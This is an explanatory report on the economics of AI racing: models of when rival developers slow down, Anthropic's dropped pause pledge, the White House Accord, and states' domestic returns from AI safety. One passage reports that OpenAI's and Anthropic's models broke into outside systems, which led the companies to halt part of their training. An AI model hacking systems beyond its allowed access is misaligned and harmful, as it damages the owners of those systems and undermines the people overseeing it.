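Racing also brings the benefits of AI sooner, and outsiders share in them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against a race but acknowledges that advanced AI might speed up economic growth and even help countries monitor arms-control agreements. In the four-developer example, if each unit of racing also brought outsiders benefits worth 27, the 9 units each developer chooses would be the best amount for everyone.

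Whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends on how much risk the delay removes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Suppose advanced AI would double everyone's income and prevent half of all deaths. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so with a year's delay the average person would forgo a gain equal to a year's current income and face an extra 0.4% risk of death. By Jones's estimate, that is as bad as a roughly 1.4% risk of death.

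Gan's common rule delays the end of the takeoff period by 51 months, which on these assumptions is as bad as a 6% risk of death. The rule removes a 69% risk of catastrophe, so the delay is easily worth it. If racing carried only a 5% risk, the delay would not be worth it. The case against racing therefore depends on the risk being substantial, although a shorter delay could still be worthwhile at a lower risk.

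People would still get some of AI's benefits during a slower race. Gan's racers give customers 45% of their compute, while developers under the common rule give them almost 95%. People would wait longer for better models but could use the existing ones much more.

### Would a cautious leader be safer?

Some developers argue that they have to stay in front because somebody less careful would otherwise take their place. A model and an experiment give this some support. In the model, by Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions. In the experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs and chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of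 a setback after winning or drawing. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often than those who were behind.

But players also chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so. A careful developer that rushes to build a lead may therefore make its competitors more reckless. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that racing in general makes opponents more likely to race. The experiment is suggestive at best, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically fragile. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment tested competitive pressure without a shared hazard.

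In Tan's model, good intentions can make a race worse. A developer that thinks it is safer than its competitor has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety, so the incentive grows the more the developer fears a catastrophe. In the earlier example, where D was 100, a developer that put its own chance of safe deployment at 60% and its competitor's at 50% would have an extra incentive of 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy for any prize, where it previously needed one above 20.

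If the developer is right that it is safer, going first lowers the risk compared with letting the competitor deploy at the same time. But two competitors can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them is wrong. Both then deploy earlier than they otherwise would, which leaves less time for safety research.

A careful developer that already leads has good reason to keep its lead, provided it spends some of it on safety. The case for speeding up to gain a lead is much weaker, because the extra speed adds to the risk immediately, while the promised caution comes later, and only if the lead turns out to be large enough. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, when five teams are equally matched, the average gap between first and second is only a sixth of the full range of capability.

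## When rival developers slow down without a binding agreement

A developer that won't slow down alone might do so if its competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two AI leaders on this point. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

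In most of the racing models above, each developer chooses its speed once. *Racing to Ruin* and a later paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that watch each other and respond. Fear of a shared catastrophe can then hold both back without a contract or law, but only under certain conditions.

### Keeping pace with safety

In the later paper, each company can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be before safety research and institutions fall behind, and it rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is above the threshold, and the hazard stays the same or grows as that company moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

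Until then, a company earns

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The numbers α and β measure how much a company gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's.

Suppose that racing at full speed adds 60 percentage points a year to a company's profit growth and takes 40 points off its rival's. If both race, each company's profits grow by 20% a year. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and both companies keep pace with it, their profits grow by 10% a year. The companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table shows the value of each outcome, in years of current profit, when both companies start at the threshold.

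| Yearly hazard rate above the threshold | Both keep pace with safety | Both race | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Only racing lasts |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.3 | Either |
| 40% | 5.0 | 2.0 | Both keep pace, and permanent racing breaks down |

With a 5% hazard, both companies expect to earn more by racing than by both slowing down, so they wouldn't want an agreement to slow down even if someone offered to enforce it. Everyone else might badly want one, because these values include only the companies' lost profits, not the harm to outsiders. Making the companies bear some of that harm, for example through liability, would make restraint easier to sustain.

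With a 20% hazard, both companies prefer keeping pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of the paper's numerical cases, slowing alone leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing.

With a 40% hazard, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival won't. Dropping to half speed lowers its profit growth by 30 points but removes the hazard until the rival catches up. In Tan's model of deployment, by contrast, developers did not slow down when the potential catastrophe was worse, because someone was certain to deploy and the danger was the same whoever did.

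When the hazard is constant, the boundaries between the three outcomes are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or 10% and 30% in the example. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall to 5% and 15%, so a 20% hazard would rule out permanent racing. Faster safety progress helps because a company gives up less growth by staying safe. If the hazard grows with the gap, patience also helps, because the danger is greatest late in a race and a patient company cares more about the profits it would lose then.

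Companies that are already above the threshold may not stop, because their existing models remain dangerous during a pause and they forgo growth while they wait for safety to catch up. In the example with a 20% hazard, two equally advanced companies will pause if the wait is shorter than about 1.6 years, and keep racing otherwise. Restraint is therefore hardest to get when capabilities are furthest ahead of safety. The safest arrangement is also not always the most profitable. With the same numbers, the companies could earn more by taking turns pushing past the threshold than by keeping pace.

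Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If outsiders can't see a company's progress until it releases a model, the company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, with a 12% hazard, keeping pace works only if progress stays hidden for less than about six months. With a 20% hazard, the limit is 2.9 years, and above 30% keeping pace works however long the delay. The embedded assessors described earlier could shorten the delay if competitors can see their findings.

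The model's weakest assumption is that safety progresses at the same rate whatever the companies do. If safety researchers need the newest AI systems to learn anything useful, a pause would slow them down too. But if a pause frees computing power for safety research, the wait would be shorter than in the model.

### Who stops first?

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that develop AI at full speed until each decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. The danger comes from development, so it ends once both have stopped, while their profits continue. If the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does. If the danger is high, the company wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

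If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, they solve this problem without an agreement. A company that stops at the right moment knows that its rival will notice, have no more reason to continue, and stop too. The competing companies still go at least as far as a monopolist would have.

Now suppose the news takes time to reach the rival. Profits respond to capability as before, but the hazard is 80% a year, which means a more than 50% chance of disaster within a year. With these profits, even a company whose rival had already stopped would carry on if the hazard were below 60%. Stopping together is worth 3.3 years of current profit to each company, racing forever is worth 1.1, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.7. The next table shows what happens if the rival stops once it learns the news.

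| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 months | 2.6 | 3.2 |

If a company takes five years to notice that its rival has stopped, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, so two companies that expect each other to race will keep racing until disaster strikes. In this example, that can happen whenever the average delay exceeds 3.3 years.

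When news takes a year to arrive, a company does better by stopping first than by racing forever, but better still by stopping second. Each company therefore holds out, hoping the other will stop first, in what economists call a war of attrition. Faster news shortens the contest by reducing the reward for holding out. With a three-month delay, the second company to stop is ahead by 0.6 years of profit, compared with 1.2 years of profit with a one-year delay.

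Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each company fears that its rival may never stop, whatever it learns. Suppose each sees a 45% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes two years on average to arrive, two willing companies may stop at the same time or race forever. If it takes 15 months, they always race forever, because they lose less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and so neither will stop at an agreed moment without it. If it takes three months, stopping first becomes attractive, and the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most 13%. If each sees less than about a 17% chance that the other is willing to stop, no monitoring is fast enough to help.

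These results hold only if the danger ends when development does. If AI systems already in use posed the same danger indefinitely, even a severe hazard wouldn't stop the race unless further development made it worse. This is a serious limitation, because developers keep selling their existing models after they stop training new ones. The later paper avoids this limitation by letting safety catch up during a pause.

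### Anthropic drops its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic said it dropped this commitment because, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Time magazine reported that the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

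That condition closely resembles the leader's strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In that model, only the most advanced company's capability creates danger, so a follower that pauses does not make anyone safer. Real followers probably add some danger of their own and push the leader to hurry. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a limit on all three would.

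But the decision is weak evidence for either paper. A company that simply found its pledge too expensive could have given the same reason, and Anthropic's valuation had risen steeply by then.

OpenAI and Anthropic halted part of their training for a time in 2026, after their models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI stopped first and Anthropic followed, a sequence that *Racing to Ruin* predicts when companies can see each other stop. But each had its own incidents to investigate, so Anthropic might have stopped anyway. Both companies also lost research time by halting, which they would not have lost by making a public statement.

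### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that 1,386 people had signed by September. Both papers support the request, since companies that can't observe one another have much less reason to slow down. But the signatures don't commit the signers' employers to anything.

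Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him. The models would predict this support from companies that want to stop only if the others do, but one would also expect it from a company that has no intention of stopping. As long as somebody is likely to refuse, a company can say "we will slow down if everyone does" with little risk of having to do it, so competitors learn little from the statement about whom to trust.

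The companies' behaviour that month gave little further evidence that rivals would slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled a large set of more autonomous products on September 29, while Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could make confident safety decisions. The delay may be less costly than it sounds, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

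In these models, developers may fail to slow down either because they see too little danger to their own profits or because each is waiting for the others. Reliable monitoring would help show which. If developers could verify one another's progress and still raced, better information would not be enough to stop them, and governments would have to make racing less profitable.

Antitrust law also limits how developers can coordinate a slowdown. In the United States, it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but a company may slow down on its own because it has seen a rival do so. The restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can arise this way, without an agreement. A plan for everyone to stop on the same date looks much more like an illegal agreement, but companies need this kind of coordination when they can't observe each other well. Guidance from regulators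 could make it legally safer to share test results without permitting a joint limit on development.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

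- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

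The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a signatory could comply fully and still race. The accord might help indirectly, because better controls could raise the safety threshold faster, which favours restraint in the later model. But the auditors report to each company's own board, and competitors can respond to one another only if they see the findings too.

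Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also suggested an oversight committee of about ten people. If the committee could inspect unreleased models and tell every signatory how far the others had got, it would supply the missing information. The regular meetings could also do some of this, but the accord isn't a law, so it can't exempt them from antitrust rules.

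The companies gave up little by signing, since they face no legal penalty for breaking the accord and most had reason to want an alternative to regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

If Anthropic slowed down before anyone else had agreed to, and let outsiders confirm that it had, competitors would have better reason to believe that its calls for a slowdown were sincere, because it would be risking falling behind.

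## What states gain at home from AI safety

When a government pays for AI safety, some of the benefit stays in the country and the rest goes to foreigners who paid nothing. A better-guarded power station mostly protects the people it supplies, while a published method for testing models can protect anyone. How much a state will do for safety without a treaty depends partly on the share of the benefit it keeps. Nobody has measured that share for AI, but economists have studied the same question for decades in military alliances and climate policy.

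### What NATO's allies paid for

Nuclear deterrence is close to a pure public good within an alliance. An American missile that deters an attack on Belgium also deters one on Denmark, and a new member doesn't weaken the threat. Conventional forces are only partly shared. An army of 100,000 on a 1,000-kilometre frontier has 100 soldiers per kilometre, but only 80 if a new ally adds 250 kilometres and no troops. The army's own government can also send it elsewhere. Some military spending helps only the country that pays for it. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) gives the example of British forces in the Falklands.

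Until the mid-1960s NATO relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. Theory predicts that small allies would leave most of the cost of this strategy to the United States, and the 1964 figures in Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) broadly fit. The United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Denmark 3.3%. Portugal spent more than its size would suggest, but it was fighting colonial wars from which its allies gained little (Harrison, *The Cold War*, university lecture slides, 2019).

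NATO then adopted flexible response, a doctrine of meeting an attack in proportion, probably with conventional forces at first, and escalating only if necessary. European allies now needed their own troops, because the fighting would start on European soil and a poorly defended country might attract the attack. Conventional and nuclear forces also became complements, since the doctrine required both. The joint-products model predicts that allies in this position will cut their spending less when others spend more, or will even increase it.

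James Murdoch and Todd Sandler had already applied the model to 12 allies in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO* (1982). Their 1984 paper used regressions to estimate how nine allies' military spending responded to one another's, and tested whether the responses changed after 1973. Cornes and Sandler report that the results strongly supported the prediction. According to Harrison, the non-nuclear allies tended to spend more when the nuclear powers did, and after 1974 the allies other than the United States increasingly raised their spending together.

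This is good evidence that private benefits affect what states contribute, but other explanations are possible. A growing Soviet threat could have led several allies to raise spending at the same time. Harrison points out that rivals also match each other's spending, and Greece and Turkey were rivals inside NATO. The date of the change is also uncertain, because Cornes and Sandler say flexible response was introduced in 1973, while Sandler and Murdoch say it was adopted in 1967. A shift in spending after 1973 fits the later date better, unless the allies took several years to adapt.

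The private share of the benefit also changed with weapons and strategy. In the 1980s the United States, Britain and France modernised their nuclear forces, which Sandler and Murdoch expected to make defence more of a shared good again. Figures that Harrison takes from a 1999 book by Sandler and Keith Hartley are consistent with that expectation. Between 1980 and 1985, the American share of NATO's costs rose from 55% to 72%, while the estimated American share of the benefits rose only from 31% to 34%. For the 1990s, Sandler and Murdoch found no sign that large allies were carrying a disproportionate burden.

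### Cleaner air and climate policy

Burning less coal slows climate change for everyone and cleans the air for people nearby. In *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, Parry, Veung and Heine (2014) calculated what each of the 20 largest emitters should charge for carbon dioxide if it ignored climate change and counted only other benefits at home. The average for 2010 was $57.50 a ton, and China's figure was $63. Most of the benefit came from fewer deaths from coal pollution, though in some countries it came from less traffic or smaller fuel subsidies.

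Charging these prices would have cut the 20 countries' emissions by 13.5%. Countries acting only in their own interest could therefore make a useful start on climate change, but they would not solve it. Their incentives to act would also vary widely. Brazil's price was negative because its fuel taxes already exceeded the local harm.

A government can clean its air without climate policy. A filter on a coal plant's chimney, for example, can remove soot without removing carbon dioxide. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (2025) finds that climate benefits make up only about a third of the total benefits of the regulations it examines. An American plan to cut power stations' emissions, for instance, was expected to bring $8.9 billion a year in climate benefits and $20.3 billion in health benefits. The paper suggests that rules aimed directly at air pollution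 might deliver the health benefits more efficiently.

Governments face the same choice with AI. A government worried about attacks on its power grid can pay to make AI models refuse to help attackers, which protects grids everywhere, or it can strengthen its own grid. If strengthening its own grid is cheaper, the domestic benefit no longer gives it a reason to fund the option that also protects other countries.

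Large countries also keep some of the climate benefit itself. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate that a ton of carbon dioxide does $1,367 of damage worldwide, of which $226 falls on the United States. Avoiding that domestic damage is enough to justify decarbonising 86% of the American economy even if no other country acts. With conventional damage estimates, which put the American loss at $22 a ton, the figure drops to 30%, and 23% would pay for itself even if climate change did no damage. So whether a large state gains by acting alone depends heavily on how bad it thinks the danger is. Bilal and Känzig urge some caution about their own estimates, and experts disagree far more about the risk from AI.

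States don't always follow such calculations. If each government counted only the damage to its own people, a country with ten times the population of an otherwise identical one would set a carbon price ten times as high. In *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in 2020 carbon prices, allowing for differences such as income and expected climate damage, and didn't find it. They suggest that lobbying, weak public support and fear of losing business to other countries may explain lax policies better than free riding does. AI companies also lobby, and governments fear losing AI business, so a state may neglect safety even when more safety would benefit it.

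Finus and Rübbelke (2008), in *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy*, examine whether local benefits persuade more countries to join a climate treaty. In their simplest model, each country either cuts emissions or doesn't. Suppose there are 20 countries, and a cut costs the country that makes it 9 and is worth 2 to every country. No country will cut alone, but five will cut together because each then gains 10 at a cost of 9. None of the five has a reason to leave, because the other four would then gain only 8 each and stop cutting. A sixth country would rather stay out and benefit for free.

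If each cut also brings 4 in cleaner air to the country that makes it, three countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, since each gains 6 + 4 = 10. The treaty shrinks from five members to three, because the other two can leave without making it collapse, and the world's total gain falls from 155 to 105. If the local benefit were 7 or more, every country would make the cut without a treaty.

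The model is simple, with identical countries that face an all-or-nothing choice. In two other versions of it, countries do more on their own, but their incentive to stay out of the treaty hardly changes. A state's private return from AI safety is therefore a reason to expect more safety at home, but not necessarily more cooperation.

### Six national returns

States can gain from AI safety in at least six ways. The last column is a rough judgement of how much each also protects people abroad.

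| What the state gains | Example | Benefit to foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Protected infrastructure | Engineers fix flaws that AI could exploit in a power grid | Large if the state shares the fixes, otherwise small |
| Secure model weights | Spies fail to copy a powerful model | Medium, since criminals can't get it either |
| Dependable military systems | A drone attacks only the targets its operators choose | Mixed |
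| Public trust and adoption | Hospitals use AI because someone has tested it | Medium, mostly through exports |
| Control of information | Chatbots avoid subjects the government forbids | None, or harm if the chatbots are exported |
| Political stability | Fewer forged videos circulate before an election | Small |

The effect on foreigners is hardest to judge for dependable weapons. A drone that misidentifies its target can kill civilians or start a war, so foreigners gain when it works properly. But commanders will use a dependable weapon more often, which harms the foreigners it targets.

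A large budget for "AI safety" may be weak evidence that a state is making the world safer, because the state could spend the money on controlling information. Stopping chatbots from criticising its leaders, for example, would protect nobody from a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

### What four governments say they want

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, emphasises security and military use. It calls for research on interpretability and control, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Under the plan, the government would also help developers guard against theft and share warnings about AI threats to critical infrastructure. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it assesses foreign models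 for security weaknesses.

Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or free speech. But the institute also funds work that helps everyone, including the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and its partners for outside research on keeping advanced AI under control. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gives trust and adoption as reasons for building a shared understanding of what AI can do.

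China's binding rules put more weight on information and political stability. Its 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, also covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Foreigners would benefit if Chinese developers prevented these dangers, but the framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it more easily than the content rules.

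The EU's AI Act aims to encourage the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It excludes military and national security uses. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI dangers, including loss of control and biological weapons.

All four governments therefore claim an interest in preventing catastrophes, alongside domestic returns that matter more to them. Their documents are weak evidence of how much the governments will pay. £15 million is about what Anthropic earned every two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Officials may also exaggerate the domestic motive in these documents, because they have to justify spending to their own taxpayers.

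### Could one large state supply safety alone?

Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might gain enough from AI safety to do this, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others.

Suppose a $10 billion research programme would prevent $50 billion of expected harm worldwide, and countries share the benefit in proportion to their income. A country with a quarter of the world's income gains $12.5 billion, so it will pay for the whole programme if nobody else does. A country with 3% gains only $1.5 billion, so it won't pay for the programme alone. If the programme also brought that smaller country $9 billion in trust, security and exports, it would gain enough to do so.

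The large country would still stop spending too soon. If a further $10 billion would prevent another $30 billion of harm, the country would refuse to spend it because its own gain would be only $7.5 billion, even though the world as a whole would be $20 billion better off.

Rivalry weakens the argument. Suppose the first programme would also help a rival build better AI, and the large country counts this as a loss of $4 billion. Its gain falls from $12.5 billion to $8.5 billion, so the programme is no longer worth its cost. The country might run the programme in secret, but then foreign developers couldn't use the results and most of the benefit to other countries would disappear.

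NATO is a misleading precedent for AI safety. The United States could protect its allies with nuclear weapons without protecting the Soviet Union, which it meant to deter, but preventing an AI catastrophe protects rivals too. A large state that provides this protection may also create part of the danger by trying to get ahead. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could encourage more racing.

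The privileged-group argument is therefore fairly convincing for methods of testing AI and defences against attack, which a state can pay for without slowing its own AI industry. It is much less convincing for restraint, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, just as a company does. Schmidt and colleagues' study of carbon prices is a further reason to doubt the argument, since having more to gain didn't by itself lead larger countries to do more.

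### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the United States government penalised an American AI company for a safety policy. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After President Trump's February order to stop using the company's technology, the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In American law, the term mainly refers to the danger that an adversary will sabotage or spy on government systems through a supplier.

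Anthropic sued. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The ban on mass surveillance protected Americans from their own government. The ban on fully autonomous weapons protected civilians in any country where the military might use them, as well as American soldiers if the weapons malfunctioned. Both limits reduced the Pentagon's freedom to decide how to use the models, which it valued.

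A government can therefore want dependable AI and still punish a developer for restricting its use. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide which lawful weapons the country uses. But regardless of who should decide, people lose protection if the company's limits are removed and no law replaces them.

The dispute also raises the expected cost of such limits for other developers. If military contracts bring a company $500 million a year in profit, and a firm policy on autonomous weapons creates a 40% chance of losing them, the policy has an expected cost of $200 million a year. The company may lose other business too. Anthropic warned investors that the conflict could hurt its reputation however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

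The same administration did support some AI safety measures. It asked OpenAI for time to test GPT-5.6 and signed the White House Accord with Anthropic and others. Those steps gave officials more information about dangerous models, or more confidence in them, without limiting what the military could do.

### Safety that crosses borders

Published safety methods and shared knowledge about risks can help developers in other countries. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied nine members of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which anyone may reuse under an open licence. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The printed list of those countries and organisations includes China, the EU and Britain but not the United States, though Americans can also read the report.

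Safer products can also protect people abroad. If a developer changes its model to satisfy European regulators, users in Kenya benefit from the European rule when the developer sells the same version everywhere, but not when it makes a separate version for Europe. China's 2023 measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can offer a different version abroad without meeting them. Protection is less likely to last when a company publishes a model's weights.

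Other measures protect only the country that takes them, or move the danger elsewhere. Climate economists call a similar problem leakage, as when a factory moves to a country without a carbon price and pollutes there instead. A developer could move its riskiest experiments to a country that doesn't inspect them. An army could keep its own soldiers safe by sending autonomous weapons that endanger foreign civilians.

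Suppose criminals use AI to launch 100 attacks a year on each of two countries, and 20% succeed. One country then improves its defences. Only 5% of attacks on it now succeed, and the criminals redirect 60 of the 100 attacks to its neighbour.

| | Successful attacks at home | Successful attacks on the neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Better defences at home only | 2 | 32 | 34 |
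| Better defences in both countries | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The first country prevents 18 successful attacks on itself, but the two countries together suffer only 6 fewer. Its private return is three times the total benefit, so it may spend more on this kind of defence than is best for both. Sharing the defences would prevent another 24 attacks in total, but a government that counted only its own losses would not share them, because some criminals would return and raise the first country's losses from 2 to 5.
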